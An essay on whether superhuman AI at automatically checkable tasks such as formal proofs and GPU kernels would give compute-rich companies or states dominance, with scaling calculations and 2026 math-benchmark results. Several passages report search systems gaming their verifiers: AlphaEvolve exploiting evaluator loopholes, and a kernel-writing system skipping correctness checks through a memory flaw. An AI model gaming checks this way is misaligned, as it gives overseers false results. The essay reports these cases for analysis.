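# What superhuman AI in checkable domains is worth to actors with the most computing power

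## Checkable tasks, rich actors and the kinds of dominance in question

A checkable domain is a field in which a computer can score a proposed answer automatically, quickly and reliably. Mathematics written in a formal language is one, because a program can confirm each step of a proof. Much of programming is another, because anyone can run the code and see what it does. Researchers usually call such domains "verifiable", and a verifier is the program or procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. AI has improved faster in these domains than in most others, largely because developers can train a model on its own attempts and reward the ones a verifier accepts. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

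Companies and states with the most computing power can run more of these attempts than anyone else, both during training and when the finished model searches for an answer. People disagree about what this is worth. Some expect superhuman skill at checkable tasks to turn into wealth, weapons and a growing lead in AI itself. Others think dominance depends on judgement about strategy, people and the physical world, which no automatic check can score. The disagreement would matter little if AI became good at everything at once, but Jacob Hilton, in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, thinks superhuman mathematical ability could come years before broad automation.

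### What makes a task checkable

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a program.

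Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a claim he calls verifier's law. He breaks verifiability into five conditions.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict takes seconds.
3. Many candidates at once: the verifier can score them in parallel.
4. Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
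5. Graded reward: the verifier can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. It is mainly that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved, but he also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample is therefore skewed, because few people were measuring progress on the tasks that would test the law. The mechanism behind it is more persuasive. A neural network learns from feedback, and a task that meets the five conditions provides a lot of informative feedback per hour.

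Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, meets all five conditions. Such a system can optimize entirely for one problem. In ordinary machine learning this would be overfitting, because the developer wants a model that works on new cases, but it does no harm when the problem is unsolved and its answer is valuable in itself.

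Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* reaches a similar conclusion by asking how far an AI can practise a task. The practice environment has to be resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). Resettability is the useful addition, since it is only implicit in Wei's list. Karpathy expects slower progress on creative and strategic tasks, and on those that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. According to Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he has since qualified this view by adding that progress also depends on what the laboratories choose to train on, as when GPT-4 turned out far better at chess than GPT-3.5, and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which AI masters tasks.

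### Six tasks on the scale

The table applies Wei's conditions to six tasks that matter to companies or armies, from the most checkable to the least. The ratings are rough.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Many at once | Low noise | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GPU kernel | yes | yes | yes | mostly | yes |
| Software patch | mostly | yes | yes | partly | partly |
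| Chip layout | mostly | estimates only | yes, at a cost | partly | yes |
| Drone design | partly | in simulation | in simulation | no | yes |
| Negotiating strategy | no | no | no | no | no |

Formal proofs rank at the top for checkability because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Their one weakness as a training task is that a proof with a single gap scores zero, the same as gibberish. Wei's remedy is to average the pass-or-fail results over many examples, which gives the trainer a smoother score to optimize.

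A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the graphics processors that run AI. The verifier compares its output with that of a trusted, slower program and then times it. Running time is an excellent graded reward, but the comparison covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and timings vary slightly from run to run. A software patch, which is a change to a program meant to fix a reported fault, can also be checked with a test suite. It is harder to check than a kernel because "fixed" depends partly on what the person who reported the fault had in mind.

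Chip layout, the placing of a circuit's components and wires, falls between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. A computer can estimate total wire length almost at once, but trustworthy figures for power and timing come from design software that may run for hours, and the final test is the finished chip. Designers therefore search using the quick estimate and hope that it tracks the chip's actual performance. An actor with more computing power can run the slower, more accurate check more often.

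The gap between easy checks and real tests is much wider for drones. A simulator can score thousands of designs for range and payload, but the only way to find out how a drone copes with wind, jamming and an enemy who adapts is to build it and fly it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) makes the point that each kind of check supports some claims but not stronger ones. When a robotic laboratory hits its targets under specified criteria, that does not establish that the material is ready for use. Likewise, a good score in a flight simulator does not establish that a drone will work in the field.

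A negotiating strategy meets almost none of the conditions for a checkable task. An AI could bargain against simulated opponents all day and be scored quickly by the money it wins, but the score would measure only its skill against simulations. A negotiation with a real government happens once and can't be reset, and the two sides may still be arguing ten years later about who got the better deal.

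People can disagree about how checkable a task is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) groups protein folding with mathematical proofs as "easy verification", and contrasts both with "shaky" cases such as thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise long before biologists could verify its side-effects. Li applies a stricter standard, under which a predicted structure is not experimental proof of what the molecule does. Li seems right, at least for anyone who wants to develop a drug.

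### The specification gap

A verifier scores only what someone set it up to score, no matter how fast and noiseless it is. The specification gap is the difference between what the verifier scores and what the user wants. Software patches are the best example because researchers have measured the gap in them.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, and an AI's patch counts as a success if it passes a set of hidden tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compared patches that passed with the developers' own, looking for inputs on which the two behave differently, and overturned 26.8% of them. Because the developers' patch was the standard, some of the overturned patches may differ only in behaviour that the bug report didn't specify. Even with a generous allowance for this, many of the patches that passed were wrong.

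The gap arises because tests cover only finitely many inputs, while proofs cover all possible inputs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes both from runtime checks, which catch a violation when it occurs in use. *SWE-Proof* supports the distinction between tests and proofs. When the researchers gave the AI a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do, patches that passed the tests almost always passed verification too, with a loss of 0.9 percentage points. With a specification in structured English, the loss was 17.8 points.

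So formal specifications nearly close the gap between passing a check and being correct, but somebody has to supply them, and they have to match what the user meant. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort in a new task that nobody can check automatically as roughly H = (ν + c)E, where E is the size of the task, ν is the share of it that is new and needs specifying, and c is the review effort as a share of E. Perfect checking removes c and leaves νE. If ν is 0.1 and c is 0.3, human effort falls from 40% of the task to 10%, and no improvement in the verifier can reduce it further. In this model, doubling the size of the project still doubles the human effort.

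Verifiers also wrongly reject good work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a report that a program crashes when it saves a user with an emoji in the name. The test checks only that an internal function turns the emoji into a question mark, without trying to save such a user. A patch that stops the crash and keeps the emoji would therefore fail. While building the test suite for *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), researchers found 28 defects in the verifiers, 24 of them false negatives. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmark scores in general, including those that make AI look weak.

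### Compute-rich actors and three tests of dominance

A compute-rich actor is a company or state that can use far more computing power on a problem than its rivals. The definition is relative, so doubling everyone's stock of chips would make no one more compute-rich. Much of the computing power that matters here is inference compute, which is used to run a trained model rather than to train it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if AI could do most or all labour, the amount of inference an actor can run would become a prime determinant of economic power, much as labour is today. This condition requires AI to do much more than checkable tasks.

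"Dominance" can mean several things, and an actor may have one kind without the others. For example, a firm could take most of the profit in chip design but be unable to coerce anybody.

**The economic test** of dominance is a lasting share of profit or growth that rivals cannot compete away. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates a temporary first-mover advantage from a self-reinforcing lead, which grows until the follower's policies can no longer restore the balance. Its simulations produce both outcomes, depending on the assumptions. They also assume AI that can replace human labour in every task, so they provide little direct evidence about an AI that excels only at proofs and programs.

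**The military test** is whether an actor can coerce or disarm a rival. This is very hard to do against a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine the rival's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Better drones or code-breaking could provide large military advantages without removing that threat.

**The research test** is whether a lead widens by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses simple mathematics for national economies that also applies to research. If two actors grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If the growth rate instead rises with the level already reached, so that Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level and k sets the pace, the ratio grows. For example, if the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1,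 with k = 0.1 per year, then after four years the leader is at 10 and the follower at about 1.7. The lead has grown from twofold to sixfold without either actor changing its effort. This calculation assumes that the follower copies nothing, and Forethought considers copying the most serious objection to its own argument.

A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger form of dominance than all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an actor whose technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an actor could prevail over all its rivals combined. In an online reading group's discussion of the book, under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), readers considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity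 would leave this team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a decisive advantage was more likely if the change came fast and took others by surprise.

### Two positions, and what has to be true

The first position holds that a lead in checkable tasks is enough for dominance. The best argument for it is that these tasks include the ones that produce power. Programs run the economy, an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, and much of AI research consists of writing code and measuring the result, so a lead in that research could produce a better AI that extends the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a vivid account of where this might lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He foresees a century of military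 progress in less than a decade, hacking that cripples much of an adversary's forces, and an economy far ahead of all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought built on such expectations. However, Aschenbrenner is writing about superintelligence in general, and his scenario includes solving robotics. His conclusion follows from checkable tasks alone only if skill at them also brings the other abilities or makes them unnecessary.

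The second position is that dominance requires judgement that checkable tasks leave out, and that technical results are only an input. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, holds that even artificial general intelligence would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it, and that the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds more concrete doubts. Progress may be continuous, with no single step that decides the contest. Robotics is advancing slowly, which limits how fast anyone can manufacture new weapons. A well-resourced rival may also steal the model. These are objections to a decisive advantage from any kind of AI, and they apply more strongly to an AI that is strong only at tasks a machine can mark.

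The first position holds only if four conditions are met. First, an actor that spends ten times as much on computing power as its rivals has to get results that they do not get for a tenth of the price. Second, those results have to stay exclusive for long enough to matter, although a rival can often copy an idea after seeing that it works. Third, they have to relieve a bottleneck, which is an input that limits total output however abundant the other inputs become. A better chip layout, for example, adds little while the factories are already full. Fourth, someone has to be able to use the results, which for a weapon means an army that has bought it, trained with it and learned what it is good for.

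The probability of a chain like this is easy to overestimate, because the whole can be unlikely even when each link looks likely. Someone who gives every link a 70% chance and treats them as independent ends up at about 24%. The links are surely not independent, since an actor that can afford the largest search probably also has the engineers and customers to make use of what it finds. Each kind of dominance also depends on some links more than others. A firm can make money for years from a result that everyone knows about if it runs the result at a scale nobody else can match, but a method of breaking into a rival's computers may lose most of its value once the rival learns of it.

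## How computing power buys results when checking is automatic

An actor with ten times its rivals' computing power can use it on checkable tasks to train a better model or to run an existing model for longer on a single problem. Both uses depend on an automatic verifier, because they produce more attempts than any team of people could check. How much the extra attempts are worth depends on how hard the problem is, how often the verifier makes mistakes and how good the model already is.

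### Training and search

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards improves the model itself by making the kind of reasoning that led to accepted attempts more likely. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI system scored 55% on a test of basic arithmetic problems about five years ago, slightly below a group of children aged nine to twelve. Mint attributes the progress since then partly to the fact that mathematics can be checked.

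This kind of training needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, a batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the batch will almost certainly contain no successes, and the model will learn nothing from it. Training therefore works best on problems the model can only sometimes solve, and developers need harder ones as it improves.

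Search at run time spends inference compute on one problem without changing the model. The actor runs the model many times, or lets it work for days, and keeps what the verifier accepts. Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once and the model gets better at every similar problem. The actor has to pay for each new search, and the model doesn't get better at the next problem unless someone trains it on the answer.

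### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by trial and error, is a good example of search at run time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists what a user has to supply: a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs and that AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

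1. The starting program goes into a database.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs in the database and puts them into a prompt, along with the user's description and advice.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The database keeps the program if it works and ranks high enough.
6. AlphaEvolve goes back to step 2 and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of model calls over several days.

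A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near-copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve therefore balances scores against variety, for example in the programs' length and complexity. One way to do this is to let several populations of programs evolve separately.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. Many of these problems ask for an object, such as a graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, while checking another graph is fast and takes little computing power, so the researchers usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search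 for a good object instead of programs that build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One model call can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

They also measured the effect of more computing power on one test problem. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than runs with two, but used more model calls in total. An actor with a lot of computing power can therefore get results sooner by using more of it per result. It doesn't need Google's AlphaEvolve to do so, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

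### What ten times as many attempts are worth

The simplest model of search assumes that attempts are independent, that each succeeds with probability p, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that one actor can afford 10,000 attempts at a problem and a richer one can afford 100,000.

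| Chance of success per attempt | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The richer actor gains almost nothing from its extra attempts at the easiest problem, because both actors are practically certain to solve it. On the hardest, both will probably fail. The extra attempts help most when each attempt has about a 1 in 39,000 chance of success, where they raise the overall chance of solving the problem from 23% to 92%. They add more than ten percentage points only when the chance per attempt is between about 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 840,000. Outside that range, a tenfold advantage in computing power rarely determines which actor solves a given problem.

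Extra computing power can still matter for very hard problems when there are a lot of them. With a thousand problems, each with a 1 in a million chance of being solved per attempt, the poorer actor would expect to solve about ten and the richer one about 95. So an actor that would be happy with any breakthrough gets more from its computing power than one that needs a particular answer.

How much extra computing power helps across a field depends on how many problems the field has at each level of difficulty. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 100 have a chance of success per attempt between 1 in 10 and certainty, another 100 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in ten billion. For hard problems, the chance of success in k attempts, each with probability p, is very close to 1 − e^(−kp). Only the product of k and p matters, so making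 ten times as many attempts has the same effect as making every problem ten times easier, and it brings another 100 problems within reach. An actor with 10,000 attempts per problem would solve about 425 problems, one with 100,000 about 525, and one with a million about 625. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 100 solutions, so each extra solution takes ten times as much computing power as it did in the previous step.

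An even spread of difficulty is only an assumption. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before if hard problems are scarcer than easy ones, and more if they are more common. There may also be some problems that a given model can't solve however often it tries.

The formula above also assumes that attempts are independent, but in AlphaEvolve each attempt builds on the best programs so far. This greatly speeds up the search when the score rewards partial progress. Suppose a solution consists of ten improvements, each with a 1 in 100 chance per attempt. If the verifier gives credit for each improvement, the search needs about 1,000 attempts. If it accepts only the finished solution, a blind search has to make all ten improvements at once, which has a 1 in 10^20 chance per attempt. Partial progress shows up in a program's running time but mostly not in the result of a proof check, so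 the formula is a better guide to proofs than to program speed.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose a model gets the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. A million attempts produce 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

More computing power doesn't improve this percentage. With ten million attempts, the verifier would accept 1,000 right answers and about 10,000 wrong ones, and somebody would still have to tell them apart. On a harder problem, where the model is right only once in a million attempts, about 0.1% of the accepted answers are right. An imperfect verifier therefore causes the most trouble on the very hard problems that only an actor with a lot of computing power can attempt. Such an actor might do better to spend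 its money on checking. In the original example, if the verifier let through only one wrong answer in 100,000, about 91% of accepted answers would be right.

The calculation also treats the verifier's mistakes as random, but a search that optimizes a score will tend to find them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for instance when the evaluator checked only selected points to test whether a function was positive. Bäuerle and colleagues report programs that got a high score by returning a type of data the evaluator didn't expect. The team added an automated critic that looks for known tricks of this kind before starting a run that needs a lot of computing power.

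In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels, claiming speed-ups of ten to a hundred times. The company later admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A human engineer would probably have been suspicious of a hundredfold speed-up, but the automatic search recorded it as the best score so far.

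### What repeated attempts have achieved

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues reported that the share of problems a model solves at least once often grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. An even spread of difficulty would produce this pattern. Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues replied in the same year that the gains depend on the verifier. They found that when tests let some wrong programs through, a weak model could not catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it made.

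Later results suggest that the gains from repeated attempts can run out even when answers are checked reliably. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematical problems with known answers. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it solved none of them.

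The likely explanation is that the problems vary widely in difficulty. A model that succeeds on 29% of problems solves some nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated attempts help only with those in between. Changing the system can help more than running it again. GPT-5 solved one problem in 32 runs that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs.

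Epoch estimated that the combined score of the models available in October 2025 would level off below 70%, no matter how many times they ran. That limit applied only to those models. Within a year, a newer model was solving problems that no mathematician had solved.

### FrontierMath Erdős

AI companies usually announce such successes without saying how many attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI put the cost of ten solutions to open problems at about $2,000. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this figure excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. Failures are probably common. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* mentions a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which only one to two percent succeeded.

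Epoch AI has since run a more controlled test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a set of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

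A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It works without human help or internet access, but it has mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the original statement, not an easier one that looks similar.

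Lean is about as good as a verifier gets, but requiring proofs in Lean makes the task harder. A model may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

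Epoch tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not yet public, solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
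|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Epoch estimates that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and all attempts together cost over $220,000. The two scores are not directly comparable, so they don't show that eleven times the money buys two and a half times the solutions. The score of two comes from a single attempt per problem under fixed rules. The score of five counts every problem that Astra solved at least once across attempts with different budgets and different software around the model, and Epoch tried some problems more often than others.

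A pricing error complicates the comparison further. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so Epoch calculated Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. At the true prices, the attempts that reached the limit had cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch corrected the results by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Astra had disproved in the benchmark run for $405.

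At true prices, the benchmark run must have cost about $37,000, and it produced three solutions. The remaining $180,000 or so produced only two more, problems 548 and 571, so the cost per new solution rose from about $12,000 to about $90,000. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few solutions, but they are consistent with each further solution costing much more than the last.

The results also fit the band of difficulty described above. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so repeated attempts at them added nothing. For problems 1, 548 and 571, the number of attempts Epoch made mattered. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and failed every time. If those 56 were all equally hard, so many failures would be unlikely unless the chance of success per attempt was below about 1.7%. Some of them may be much easier than that, since three failures are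 weak evidence of how hard a single problem is.

Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release earlier that month. Those do not count towards any model's benchmark score, because OpenAI obtained them outside Epoch's rules.

### When a better model beats a larger budget

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an actor with budget B can make B/c attempts, and its overall chance of success depends on Bp/c. A better model therefore helps more than a tenfold increase in budget if it raises p/c, the chance of success per dollar, more than tenfold.

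A cheaper model is sometimes better value than a stronger one. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per word of input and a thirtieth as much per word of output. On a simple problem, the cheaper model needed only about twice as many calls, so it cost much less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a cheap model sometimes gave better results than using strong models alone, perhaps because it added variety.

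Better models have the largest advantage on long problems. Epoch suggests treating a proof, crudely, as a series of steps that all have to be right. With ten steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right, a model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. If a better model gets each step right 70% of the time, its chance of success is about 29 times higher. For a proof with 30 steps, it is about 24,000 times higher. An actor with the weaker model could perhaps run 29 times as many attempts, but no actor is likely to have enough computing power to run 24,000 times as many. In real proofs, a wrong step doesn't always ruin the attempt, because a model can notice the mistake and go back.

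Good advice can have a similar effect. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of point set, and at first it found only mediocre ones. When they told it that a set of a particular, smaller size was possible, without saying how to build it, its results improved immediately and eventually matched that size. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. An actor with the right mathematician might therefore get better results than one with more computing power but no such expert.

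In the Erdős test, all five models had a budget of $300 per problem. Only Astra solved any, even though it cost about twice as much to run as GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, while the other four models each failed at it. One failed attempt per model is weak evidence, but those four also failed on the 67 other problems.

The October release is further evidence that a better model is valuable. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried about 4,000 problems with an unreleased model, mostly with one prompt each, and obtained 372 families of results. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours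 of ChatGPT Pro thinking per family, which is still very little for an open problem.

These claims need some caution because OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims about solving problems with a single agent should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Many of the proofs are easier to trust because they come with Lean versions, but there were no Lean versions of the three manuscripts that OpenAI had withdrawn by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

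If the claims hold up, a compute-rich actor's strongest advantage is a model that nobody else has. Rivals can partly make up for a smaller search budget with patience or expertise, but they cannot run a model that its owner keeps private. Training such a model also takes a lot of computing power, so the actor with the best model will often also have the largest search budget.

That budget matters most when the best model fails on its first try and no better one exists yet. OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing power to produce its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

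## What a lead in mathematics is worth

Mathematics is a good field for studying what an actor gains from results nobody else has, because automatic checking works better there than almost anywhere else. A theorem gives its owner power only if somebody can turn it into something useful, such as a way to read a rival's messages or train AI more cheaply.

### Hilton's forecast and the replies

Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a world in which an actor could have a huge lead in mathematics and little else. He thinks it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI will be vastly superhuman in formal fields but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs, and that world output will grow by less than 10% a year. He counts an AI as vastly superhuman if it could return a formal proof or disproof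 within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal one in ten years. The forecast leaves out AI that speeds up its own development, as well as a catastrophe or coordinated slowdown, any of which could make it wrong.

Hilton's main reason is that mathematics is checkable. In other fields where automatic feedback is easy to get, such as board games, developers needed fairly little research to reach superhuman performance. He also points out that in four years AI went from struggling with grade-school mathematics to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To go beyond human level, he thinks developers mainly need a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal language.

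He expects other work to lag because feedback on it is slow and expensive. It may take a year to learn whether a business decision was good, and collecting enough such feedback could take two to five years or more. He also extrapolates AI companies' revenue from about 0.01% of world output when he wrote to about 1% by 2033, which assumes two tenfold increases over eight years. This is his weakest argument, because growth in a young industry can change a lot within a year.

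Hilton expects such an AI to upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, and to speed up the applied sciences noticeably without upending them. Most experimental sciences are held back by things other than a lack of theorems. He thinks the consequences might be greatest in cryptography, formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification) and programming languages.

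Some readers thought he was underestimating the effects. One argued that cheap proofs could create new industries. In some fields, engineers may already be able to describe everything mathematically, but they build and test prototypes because this is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. With cheap proofs, a firm might go through dozens of designs a day for $1,000, when each used to take six months and $50,000. The reader couldn't name such an industry, although someone else suggested protein design.

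Another reader doubted that proofs are the main limit even in mathematics. Some mathematicians had told him that the hard part is having new ideas about what to prove, which are much harder to check than proofs. The two replies are compatible. If proofs become very easy to produce, the actors with many precise questions whose answers they can use will gain most, and they may not be the ones with the most computing power.

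### What AI had proved by December 2026

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are the largest body of evidence. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 main problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions from roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%. The model therefore does not meet Hilton's definition, unless most of the remaining problems would have taken a human more than ten years.

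About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. One of these is the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes OpenAI's three withdrawals to a sign error and reports that the company revised 14 more manuscripts. The Lean proofs may also not establish the intended results, because as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

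OpenAI's best-known claim came a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can. In its solution, a smooth external force sets a still fluid in motion, and a vortex then spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up.

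OpenAI told some groups of AI agents to look for a proof that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof. The work used about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate 1 million to 20 million tokens for an average result in the October release, so by that estimate the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many.

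Independent checking has since gone fairly well for the most famous results, though it has also turned up problems:

- **6 October:** A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result differs from the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.
- **19 October:** Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked another of the October results, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers.
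- **10 November:** Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted its proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says they checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page argument.
- **21 November:** Independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that a Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis was valid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had produced its 17 million lines with the company's model Claude.

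People have been much slower to understand these proofs than to check them. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. This delay matters less if the result is a method that a computer can run, but if its value lies in a new idea, somebody has to extract the idea before it can be used.

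### Breaking ciphers

Cryptography is the most direct route from a mathematical result to power. Two computers that have never been in contact can use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt their messages with that key and a symmetric cipher such as AES. Digital signatures, which also use public-key cryptography, show who sent a message or a software update. The security of all these methods depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that a quick solution is impossible.

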